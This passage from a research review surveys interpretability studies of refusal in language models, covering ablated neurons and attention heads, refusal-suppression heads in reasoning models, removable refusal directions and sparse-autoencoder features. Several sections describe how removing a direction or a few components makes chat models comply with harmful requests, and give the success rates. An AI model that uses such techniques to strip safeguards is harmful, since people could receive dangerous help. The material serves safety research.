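The list of neurons also depends on the choice of tokens. When Liu and colleagues replaced the refusing token with a different one, only 30% of the top neurons stayed the same. They consider this correct behavior for a method meant to find whatever drives a chosen output. But it means that a list of refusal neurons consists partly of neurons that produce one particular opening word.

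Ablating the top 50 neurons reduced the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating any number of neurons had no effect. This is the clearest failure to find a small set of refusal neurons, but the method may partly explain it. Gemma models normalise the residual stream at more points, and Liu and colleagues found that with this extra normalisation, the ordinary formula for c(n) selects early neurons that don't matter.

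High scores alone are weak evidence. The researchers also ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B for six behaviors unrelated to safety, such as choosing between English and Chinese or recognising a maths problem. The method found high-scoring neurons for all six, but ablating them had no effect.

They also compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B to see which weights safety training had changed. Every change above their threshold was in the attention layers, and none affected the neurons their method had identified. They infer that training redirected attention to send refusal signals through existing neurons. Zhou and colleagues found something different in Llama 2, where replacing only the chat model's attention weights with the base model's left it almost as safe as before. Most of what safety training added to that model must therefore be outside the attention weights, even though disabling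 a single head can have a large effect. Both findings may be right, since the models come from different developers with different training methods.

### Heads in models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their reply, and refusal can fail during that reasoning. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict from the last layer's activations whether a model would refuse, and applied it to each token of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose early and stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply over the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no such drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

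To find the cause of the drop, the researchers ran the probe separately on each head's output at that point. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores, and the researchers call them refusal suppression heads. Removing the most negative ones reduced the rate of harmful replies to below 10%. Two of the poorly aligned models had started at 31% and 32% on one of the test sets. The threshold for removal was 3%, but the paper is unclear about whether this means 3% of all heads or 3% of the suppression heads.

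This result matters for the component account because it shows that some heads work against refusal. A search only for heads whose removal reduces refusal would miss them. The result also suggests that a model that fails to refuse may still have recognised the harm.

Some of the evidence is close to circular. Yin and colleagues report that the probe's refusal score more than doubled as they removed more of these heads. But the probe adds up contributions to the last layer, and they had selected the heads for their negative contributions, so removing them should raise the score almost automatically. The fall in harmful replies is more convincing because it was measured independently of the probe. However, it was measured by a judge model that detects harm, and such a judge also counts nonsense as harmless. Yin and colleagues knew of this danger, so they rescaled the outputs after ablation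 to keep the text coherent, and tested full replies only with the smaller sets of heads because removing many can make generation collapse.

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied models that let users turn reasoning off. Qwen3 does this by leaving nothing between the opening and closing tags of its reasoning section. Turning reasoning off made the models safer. Qwen3-4B gave harmful replies to 15.4% of harmful requests with reasoning off, compared with 22.9% with it on. Some heads, mostly in lower layers, attended strongly to the empty section just before the first word of the reply. One head, for example, attended to the word "assistant" when reasoning was on and to the empty section when it was off.

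Removing these heads weakened the refusal signal at the empty section more than removing random heads did. The signal is again a probe score, based on the difference between activations for harmful requests that the model refused and those it answered. The experiment therefore shows that the heads help make refusal detectable at that position, but not that the model answers more harmful requests without them.

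Yan and colleagues rewrote harmful requests to make refusal more certain, then selected the neurons whose activations rose most between the original and rewritten versions. Setting these neurons to zero increased the rate of harmful replies by 13.26% on average, while setting the same number of random neurons to zero reduced it by 2.19%. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced accuracy in mathematics by 18.19%, compared with 7.32% for random neurons. The selected neurons evidently affect more than refusal. This could be because they have several functions or because zeroing them damages the model generally.

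### Why the ablation results conflict

The table compares experiments that removed or disabled components and then looked at the replies.

| Study | Model | Parts disabled | How | Result on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and Obeso | Llama-2-7b-chat | 6 heads | Ablated, or given harmless outputs | Still refuses |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | 1–5 heads | Output shrunk almost to zero | Answers 0–2 points more |
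| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | 1–5 heads | Attention flattened | Answers 63–68 points more |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 2 chat models | About 3% of weights | Set to zero | Answers over 90%, up from 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 50 neurons | Set to zero | Gives harmful help on 3 of 520 |
| Yan and colleagues | Average over several models | Selected neurons | Set to zero | 13.26% more harmful replies |

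*Differences between models* probably explain part of the variation among neuron studies, since the same method applied to the same number of neurons had effects ranging from none in Gemma-2-9B to a 61% reduction in the gap in Qwen3-4B. They can't explain the sharpest conflict, because the first three rows concern the same model.

*Redundancy* fits the first, second and fourth rows well, since six heads may write only a small part of the refusal signal, while 3% of all weights could carry most of it. The third row is harder to explain, because in the ten-head model described earlier, a single head could stop a refusal only by writing −5 units or less.

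Something like this may happen when attention is flattened. A flattened head still writes to the residual stream, but it writes an average over the whole prompt, which it would rarely produce in normal use. If refusal needed the head's usual output, shrinking that output to nothing should do at least as much damage as flattening. The large effect of flattening may therefore come from the abnormal signal that the head adds. If so, the experiment shows that one head can disrupt refusal, but not that refusal depends on that head.

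Zhou and colleagues selected heads separately for each method, and the two top-ten lists hardly overlapped, so the second and third rows probably involve different heads. Disabling the same head in both ways on the same prompts would show whether the method itself makes a difference.

The prompts differed too. Arditi and Obeso used Llama 2's own chat format, and their six heads acted at a bracket in that format. Zhou and colleagues used a plain layout with the labels "Query" and "Answer", to avoid effects from what the model had learned about its chat format. The model still refused 96% of harmful requests in this layout, which lacks the bracket, but it may have done so through a different mechanism, perhaps one with less redundancy.

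In Qwen3-4B, the measured effect of ablating the same 50 neurons depends heavily on how refusal is measured. Liu and colleagues report a harmful-help rate of 0.6% on the set of 520 prompts. In a smaller test, which judged only the first 60 tokens of each reply, the ablation turned 12 of 14 refusals (86%) into compliance. The gap most likely arises because the smaller test counted any reply without a refusal as compliance, including the warnings. On its own, that test would have suggested that the 50 neurons are necessary for refusal.

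The same problem could have inflated the result of Wei and colleagues, who counted a reply as an answer if it lacked the usual refusal phrases. It is unlikely to explain the effect of flattened heads, because the phrase list that Zhou and colleagues used includes "illegal", "unethical", "harmful" and "However", so most warnings would have counted as refusals.

Incoherent output can bias the measured effect in either direction. Zhou and colleagues counted very short or repetitive replies as harmless, and their measured effect fell when they disabled more than about three heads because the model began to write nonsense. Their figures may therefore understate how often refusal failed. Phrase matching alone can overstate it, because nonsense that contains no refusal phrase counts as an answer. When Liu and colleagues ablated 1,000 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, all 12 prompts that the model had refused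 counted as answered, but about half of the replies were degraded. With 50 neurons ablated, 5 of the 12 counted as answered. Wei and colleagues report stable accuracy on general tasks, which makes nonsense a less likely explanation for their result, although multiple-choice accuracy can survive damage that shows up in longer text.

Setting activations to zero instead of their average seems to matter less for neurons than for heads. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer as the selected ones, changed the gap by no more than 1%, so zeroing in itself does little harm. The control isn't perfect, because searches tend to select very active neurons, which move further from their normal state when set to zero.

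*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) studies models that take both images and text. It sets each candidate neuron to an average activation instead of zero, then compares the drop in the probability of refusal with the drops for 300 control neurons from similar layers. After patching, the size of the activation vector stayed within about 0.5% of its original value on average. The procedure then repeats the search to find neurons that take over when the first ones are disabled. These steps address both redundancy and abnormal values, but the score is still a probability of refusal, and the Qwen3-4B result shows how far such a score can differ from what a model agrees to do.

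## Experiments that add or remove directions

Zeroing 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B mostly changed how the model declined, but removing a single direction can change whether a model declines at all. Arditi and colleagues showed this in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Later work broadly confirms that one direction can control refusal, but researchers disagree about how many such directions a model has, what they represent and whether ordinary refusals depend on them.

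### One direction in thirteen models

For each model, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in means at every layer and at every token of the chat format that follows the instruction. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would give 160 candidate vectors. They kept the vector that did best on 32 more instructions of each kind. Removing it had to stop refusals of harmful instructions, adding it had to cause refusals of harmless ones, and it had to change the model's behaviour as little as possible otherwise.

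The chosen direction was tested on 100 new harmful instructions and 100 new harmless ones. The unmodified models refused nearly all the harmful instructions. Removing the direction at every layer and token position lowered the refusal rates. A separate classifier judged many of the new replies unsafe, so the models were not just writing gibberish. Adding the direction at the one layer it came from made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

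Removing the direction had few side effects. On tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, the scores of the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that many of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, topics close to those that models refuse.

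The effect of removing the direction also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7b-chat gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 requests without this prompt but only 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, whose system prompt is minimal, the figures were 74.8% without the prompt and 79.2% with it. So the direction is not necessary for every refusal in Llama 2. The guidelines may make the model refuse through some other mechanism, although Arditi and colleagues doubt that the prompt's content fully explains the difference.

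They describe their paper as an existence proof, not a careful study of how best to extract a direction. Choosing the best of many candidates can show that one direction works, but not that it is the only one. Inducing refusal by adding a direction is especially weak evidence that it is the only one, since adding many other directions could also make the model refuse. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that inducing refusal by adding a vector does not by itself establish that a single direction reliably controls it.

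### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions that pass the same tests. They used gradient descent to find a vector, instead of subtracting averages. Adding more of the vector should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the replies to harmless ones.

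In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, these optimised directions induced refusal more effectively than difference in means and had fewer side effects. The loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA was 40% smaller on average. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered accuracy from 55.8% to 47.8%, while removing the optimised one lowered it to 51.4%. Some of the earlier side effects therefore came from how researchers had found the direction, probably because difference in means also picks up properties other than refusal.

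Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given N unit vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another, they define a cone as every vector of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

The cones exclude negative amounts of the directions that define them because these would work against refusal. To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and removed each in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported more dimensions, possibly because their residual streams are wider. The stream has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

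A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if its decision to refuse depends on only one number. In the invented model, a harmful prompt produces 5 units along r and 5 along s, which is at right angles to r. Suppose the model refuses when the sum of these two amounts exceeds 6. Removing r, s, or any direction between them leaves a sum of at most 5, so the model complies. Adding 7 units along any of these directions to a harmless prompt makes it refuse. Every direction in this two-dimensional cone therefore passes both the removal and addition tests, although the later layers use only the sum.

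Wollschläger and colleagues also found that two directions can be at right angles without acting independently. They optimised a direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, then removed each of the two in turn while measuring the other on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers. Within a single layer, removing a direction does not affect any direction at right angles to it, so the effect must have come from the computation between layers.

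They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions r and s satisfy it if, at every layer,

cos(x, r) = cos(x₋ₛ, r) and cos(x, s) = cos(x₋ᵣ, s)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, x is the stream in an ordinary run, and x₋ₛ is the stream in a run with s removed throughout. In words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other is present.

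They found several directions that approximately met this condition, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those found before it. Each clearly affected refusal, though later ones tended to have weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a steadily larger effect, and removing four had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase.

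Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their results are good evidence that more than one signal contributes to refusal, but not that refusal involves more than one decision. In the invented model, neither r nor s affects the amount of the other, and removing both lowers the sum further than removing one, yet there is only one threshold. The search may also have missed some mechanisms, because they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may limit what the directions capture.

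### Harmfulness and refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a difference-in-means direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes the two by examining cases where the model errs, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models, the researchers measured whether activations on these prompts were closer to activations on refused harmful requests or to activations on answered harmless ones.

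Prompts grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, so a harmful request lay near other harmful requests even if the model went on to answer it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers of the chat format, they grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. The two directions are almost at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1 according to the researchers' slides.

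Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two effects apart, the researchers devised a task in which the answer to a harmful request should sound like agreement. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their examples came out as follows:

| Request | Intervention | Answer |
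|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Add refusal direction | No |

The last row is the most informative. With the refusal direction added, the model answered "No" about the bomb, as it would if the direction promoted refusing words whatever the question. If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The third row alone would have been weak evidence, because the model answers "No" about the cake anyway.

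This result also makes the explanations that steered models generate hard to interpret. When Gemma's output describes yoga as dangerous, the added direction may have changed how the model represents yoga. It may equally have started a refusal, which the model then completed with the kind of reason that usually follows one. The same uncertainty applies to the earlier patching experiment, in which Llama 2's output described pies as harmful or illegal.

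The researchers also report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed how the models represented harmfulness, which supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method that ties the two directions together, also finds that they are separable. Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions from the format tokens after the request, so the direction they chose is probably closer to refusal than to harmfulness. If so, a model without that direction may still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

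### Eleven categories of refusal

Most of these experiments concern safety. Joad and colleagues computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities and needless refusals of safe prompts. They did this in versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones for each category.

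The directions for different kinds of refusal differed considerably. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4–0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

Joad and colleagues compared the effects of 11 directions on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma 2, adding any of the directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for harmful requests and 93% for harmless ones. The direction for incomplete questions had a weaker effect in the other models, where the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests were 65% and 70% in Llama 3 and 50% and 47% in Qwen. None of the directions made the models much better at refusing harmful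 requests while answering harmless ones.

Rates this close to 100% show little about how the directions differ, because a model that refuses everything gets the same score whatever caused the refusals. The results at lower strengths are more useful. For every direction, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together with strength, although somewhat more gradually for the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues infer that all the directions act as one control for whether the model refuses.

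The directions did affect how the model refused. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, while the one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals due to missing knowledge or safety. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, most in Llama and least in Gemma, and the type of direction added influenced the reason the model gave.

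Removing directions gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues measured the share of previously refused prompts that the model no longer refused, first after removing each category's direction and then after removing a single direction computed from a mixture of prompts from all 11 categories.

| Model | Directions from one category | Direction from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |
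| Llama 3 8B | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14.1% | 81.1% |

Simple geometry could explain why removing the average of the category directions works when removing a single one does not. Suppose that each category's direction consists of a part c common to all categories and a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles. If the cosine between any two categories is 0.5, each direction has a cosine of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with c, so removing one direction removes 0.71² = 50% of a signal along c. Averaging the 11 directions preserves c and shrinks the separate parts. The average has a cosine of about 0.96 with c, so removing it removes about 92% of the signal. If the model refuses whenever a modest amount of c remains, the difference between 50% and 92% could determine whether it refuses in almost every case.

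The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on several sets of safety prompts but left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% in the non-safety categories. This is hard to reconcile with their other test, in which removing the main safety direction from Gemma 2 affected only 1.8% of refusals. Differences between the prompt sets may explain some of the gap.

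Joad and colleagues looked for the common part with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express an activation as a sum of a few active directions, called features, chosen from a large set. For each category, they selected the ten features active much more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small set of features recurred across categories, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few and corresponded to particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers.

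Steering with the average of a category's ten features again raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, while random features had much weaker effects. Directions rebuilt from each category's top features had an average cosine of 0.85–0.97 with the originals. Different refusal directions could therefore be different mixtures of overlapping features, as the geometric explanation requires. The features' labels are less reliable. A language model helped write them, and it described some shared features as being about harm in one dataset and about the model's abilities in another.

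### A separate direction for each layer

Arditi and colleagues removed the same vector from every layer, although the difference in means changes from layer to layer. A small replication from July 2026 tested whether this matters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The experimenter computed a direction for each layer from 297 harmful prompts that the model had refused and 297 harmless ones. The most effective single direction came from layer 12.

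The replication compared three interventions on 100 harmful requests. Removing layer 12's direction from every layer left a measured refusal rate of 3%. Removing each layer's own direction from that layer also left 3%, and doing so in every layer except layer 12 left 2%. The experimenter concluded that many layers carry refusal redundantly and that none of them is necessary.

The experiment shows that intervening at layer 12 isn't necessary, but not that the layers contain separate copies of the mechanism, because the residual stream carries the output of one layer to the next. If the directions in layers 11, 12 and 13 are similar, removing those from layers 11 and 13 would delete most of what layer 12 needs or adds. The outcomes are also too close to the limit to rank the interventions. A score based on the start of the reply did separate them, falling to −3.67 with layer 12's direction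 but only to about −1 with the layers' own directions.

The other limits are that the experiments used a single model and detected refusals by keyword. The few remaining "refusals" were compliant replies that contained words such as "illegal" or "cannot". The keywords also wrongly flagged 15 of 100 harmless requests as refused before any intervention. Most of these requests lacked the material they referred to, and the model replied that it had received no list or article. Adding layer 12's direction then produced 99 refusals in 100, an increase too large for these errors to explain. At a different scale, the same direction made the model repeat "prohibited" until it reached the length limit.

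### Reasoning models

In the reasoning models that Yin and colleagues studied, the refusal signal could collapse at the end of the reasoning. A direction taken from the prompt may therefore affect the reply less than it does in an ordinary chat model.

Steering can alter a model's reply directly or through the reasoning text, which the model reads before replying. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) separates these effects. The researchers steered the model while keeping the reasoning it had written without steering, letting it write new reasoning under steering, or removing the reasoning entirely. They compared how often it complied with harmful instructions, all of which it refused under normal conditions, and concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal.

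*Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* reports that removing one direction was not enough to suppress refusal in the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but removing several was. The author computed these directions for separate topics of harmful request, and the cosines between them were around 0.3. Scores on 100 general-knowledge questions changed little except in the largest model, where the author suspects a loss of numerical precision.

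This does not show that refusal in these models needs several dimensions. By the same calculation as before, topic directions with a cosine of 0.3 between them would each remove only 30% of a signal along their common part, so one direction from a good mixture of topics might do as well as several narrow ones. Removing more directions also removes more unrelated information, so the experiment needs a comparison with removing the same number of random directions. The author also suggests that removing a single direction no longer works in recent models, especially those with more than 4 billion parameters, but it clearly worked in the Llama-3.1-8B replication.

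### Could these interventions use an idle pathway?

Even a direction that reliably controls refusal may not be one that the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For*, describe how this can happen when an experimenter copies only the part of an activation that lies along a direction v. To copy that part from run A into run B, the experimenter computes

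x_B′ = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 4 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, but no later component uses it. The second can trigger refusal, but it is 0 on every prompt. Copying the whole activation from a harmful run into a harmless one gives (4, 0) and has no effect. Copying only the part along v = (1, 1)/√2 gives (2, 2), and the second coordinate may now cause a refusal. The direction appears to carry refusal because copying along it uses the difference in the first coordinate to change the second, which is otherwise always 0.

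Removal can go wrong in the same way. Deleting v from the harmful activation (4, 0) gives (2, −2). If negative values of the second coordinate suppress refusal, the model stops refusing, even though neither coordinate had contributed to its refusal.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. They used optimisation to find two directions meant to encode the order of the two names in the sentence, one in the neuron activations inside an MLP layer and one in the residual stream. They then compared copying along each direction with two controls, copying the whole activation and copying along the direction after removing the part that the relevant later weights map to zero.

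| What they copied | Reduction in the gap between the names | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: found direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Stream: found direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream: readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction fails both controls, while the residual stream direction passes. Copying the whole MLP activation should transfer at least as much information about the names as copying the direction alone, but it slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer in general because, at a given point in the model, earlier components can influence later ones only through it. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so activity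 along many of the layer's directions adds nothing to the stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the paper they are answering. They see such cases as genuine facts about how networks represent information across many neurons. They also argue that the control based on readable parts can reject a correct direction. In their toy network, an input x produces the three hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. Only the third value carries the input to the output, so (0, 0, 1) is the right direction. But part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), cancels out in the output, and copying along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), achieves only 20% of the effect.

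This example depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If that part is scaled up to length one, it produces the full effect, but the false direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, then passes the control too. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that this control alone can't show whether a direction is faithful.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. They argue that a search has found nothing relevant if the resulting direction reverses only 4.2% of predictions, and that a change in the logit gap can look large when almost no predictions change. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had optimised each direction on a single pair of facts, which risks overfitting. But Wu and colleagues reproduced the main contrast in GPT-2, where interventions changed about 70% of predictions as intended in the residual stream and 4% in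 the MLP activations. The two groups disagree more about how to interpret the weak MLP result than about the result itself.

For refusal, the objection is weakest against difference in means. In the two-coordinate example, subtracting the averages gives (4, 0). This difference has no part along the idle coordinate, so adding or removing it would have no effect. More generally, adding the full difference to the average harmless activation gives exactly the average harmful one. The intervention can still create unusual values on individual prompts, or in layers other than the one that supplied the direction. The July replication reduces the concern about other layers, because removing each layer's own direction worked about as well as removing layer 12's direction from every layer.

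Wu and colleagues' criticisms also don't apply well to Arditi and colleagues' result. The effects on refusal were large, and the test prompts were separate from those used to find the direction. The restoration experiment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also reassuring, because it inserted projections from the model's ordinary runs on harmful prompts and recovered most of the lost refusal signal.

The optimised directions of Wollschläger and colleagues are at greater risk of including a part along an idle coordinate, because gradient descent favours any vector that changes the replies. The team recognised this risk and found that changes to the wording of a prompt could weaken one of their independent directions and reduce refusals. This shows that text can affect the direction, but not that the part that varies is the part that causes refusal. In the two-coordinate example, the projection on v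 also varies with the prompt, from 0 to about 2.8. A stronger test would copy the projections on each direction between ordinary harmful and harmless runs, then repeat this with only the part that varies across natural prompts. A direction that kept its effect would be a much better candidate for something the model normally uses to refuse.

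## Evidence from sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs

Difference in means and the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues both start from prompts that researchers have already sorted into harmful and harmless. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions from a model's activations without these labels, so it could in principle show whether refusal has its own directions among the thousands a model uses. But two of the main SAE studies of refusal used the refusal direction to choose which features to examine.

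### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train separately from the language model. It takes an activation x, often the residual stream after one layer. An encoder turns x into a long list of numbers z, the feature activations, and a decoder rebuilds x from them as closely as it can:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets negative or small values to zero. Training on a large amount of text minimises

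|x − x̂|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are active at once. λ sets the balance between the two. Top-k SAEs have no sparsity penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

There are usually many more features than dimensions in the stream, but only a few are active on any token. Each feature corresponds to a direction because the decoder adds up its columns:

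x = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + ε

The vector dⱼ is column j of W_dec, and ε is the SAE's reconstruction error. Raising zⱼ by 3 adds 3dⱼ to the activation, which is ordinary steering.

Ablating a feature removes less than deleting its direction. Suppose two features have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and activations of 2 and 5, so that their sum is x = (5, 4). Setting the first feature to zero gives (3, 4). Projecting out d₁ gives (0, 4), because this also deletes what the second feature contributes along d₁. If refusal depends on the total along one direction, one might have to ablate many features to match the effect of removing that direction.

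Difference in means produces one direction for a chosen contrast, while an SAE produces tens of thousands without identifying which ones matter for refusal. Researchers still have to select features, and their selection depends on their assumptions about refusal.

### Amplifying one feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, selected features without using a refusal direction. They trained a Top-k SAE with 24,576 features on the stream after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model. Their candidates were the fewer than 100 features active on at least two tokens of one refusal to write a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. They held candidates at a high value on 250 other prompts and found several that increased refusals. The table gives the results for the most effective one.

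| Setting of the feature | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

A feature from one refusal about one topic thus increased refusals across many kinds of harm. It also increased refusals of safe prompts. At a setting of 10, these rose by 35 percentage points, slightly more than refusals of unsafe prompts. In a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 60% to 80%, and the general-knowledge score fell from 68% to 59%.

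Amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini probably lowers benchmark accuracy because holding any feature at a high value on every token damages the model's performance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities, but accuracy could fall even further when they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead. One reply in that condition credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They also found no benchmark question that the model refused when steered with the refusal feature. Arditi and colleagues reported much smaller losses, but they measured them after removing a direction rather than amplifying a feature.

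These experiments show that the feature can induce refusal. They do not show that Phi-3 Mini needs it for its ordinary refusals.

### Harm features and refusal features

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for features that ordinary refusals depend on. At each layer, they took the ten features whose decoder columns were closest to the refusal direction. For each prompt, they then kept the 20 features from the combined set with the largest estimated effect on the first token of the reply. They estimated these effects with attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each feature, for all features at once.

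Reversing the sign of the selected features suppressed refusals in both models. Choosing features only by their closeness to the refusal direction worked in Llama but failed in Gemma. Choosing them only by estimated effect mostly failed, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to the method's reliance on a single token.

Yeo and colleagues then ran the search separately on seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. They call these refusal features and the rest harm features. Suppressing the refusal features stopped more refusals than suppressing the harm features did, even for requests in the category that the harm features came from. In Llama, suppressing the harm features alone had little effect on refusal.

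The researchers tested whether harm features drive refusal features by multiplying the harm features' activations by −3 and measuring the refusal features at the chat-format tokens after the request. For comparison, they did the same with random feature sets 100 times as large.

| Model | Features reversed | Drop in refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
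| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

This result is consistent with a chain from harm features to refusal features, but the random features are a weak control. Yeo and colleagues chose both the harm and refusal features because they were close to the same direction. Reversing a harm feature therefore pushes the stream away from that direction, which could weaken the refusal features even if no component in between uses the harm feature. Random features are not aligned with that direction. A stronger control would push the stream equally far along the refusal direction without changing any harm feature.

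The labels for the two groups are also uncertain, because a feature for harmful requests in general would appear in all seven categories and so be counted as a refusal feature. The search could also miss important harm features, since the harmfulness direction in Llama 2 is almost at right angles to the refusal direction.

A separate test partly supports the name "refusal features". Yeo and colleagues trained classifiers on plainly worded requests and tested them partly on disguised harmful requests that the models had answered. The classifiers had to distinguish these from requests like those the models refuse. A classifier using only the refusal features was 86% accurate in Gemma and 75% in Llama, compared with 68% and 51% for one using the whole residual stream. The refusal features evidently follow the model's response more closely than they do the harmfulness of the request.

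### Features that stay dormant until others are suppressed

Ablating a fixed set of features can fail if other features take over their role. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of this in the same two models, using 861 harmful prompts. They again started with the features nearest the refusal direction and added more until ablating the set turned a refusal into a harmful answer. They then pruned the set greedily, discarding small random blocks of features when these barely affected the probability of "I".

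Over all prompts, this left 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Ablating them led to harmful answers on 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama, up from under 1% and about 8%. Ablating equally many random active features had this effect on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

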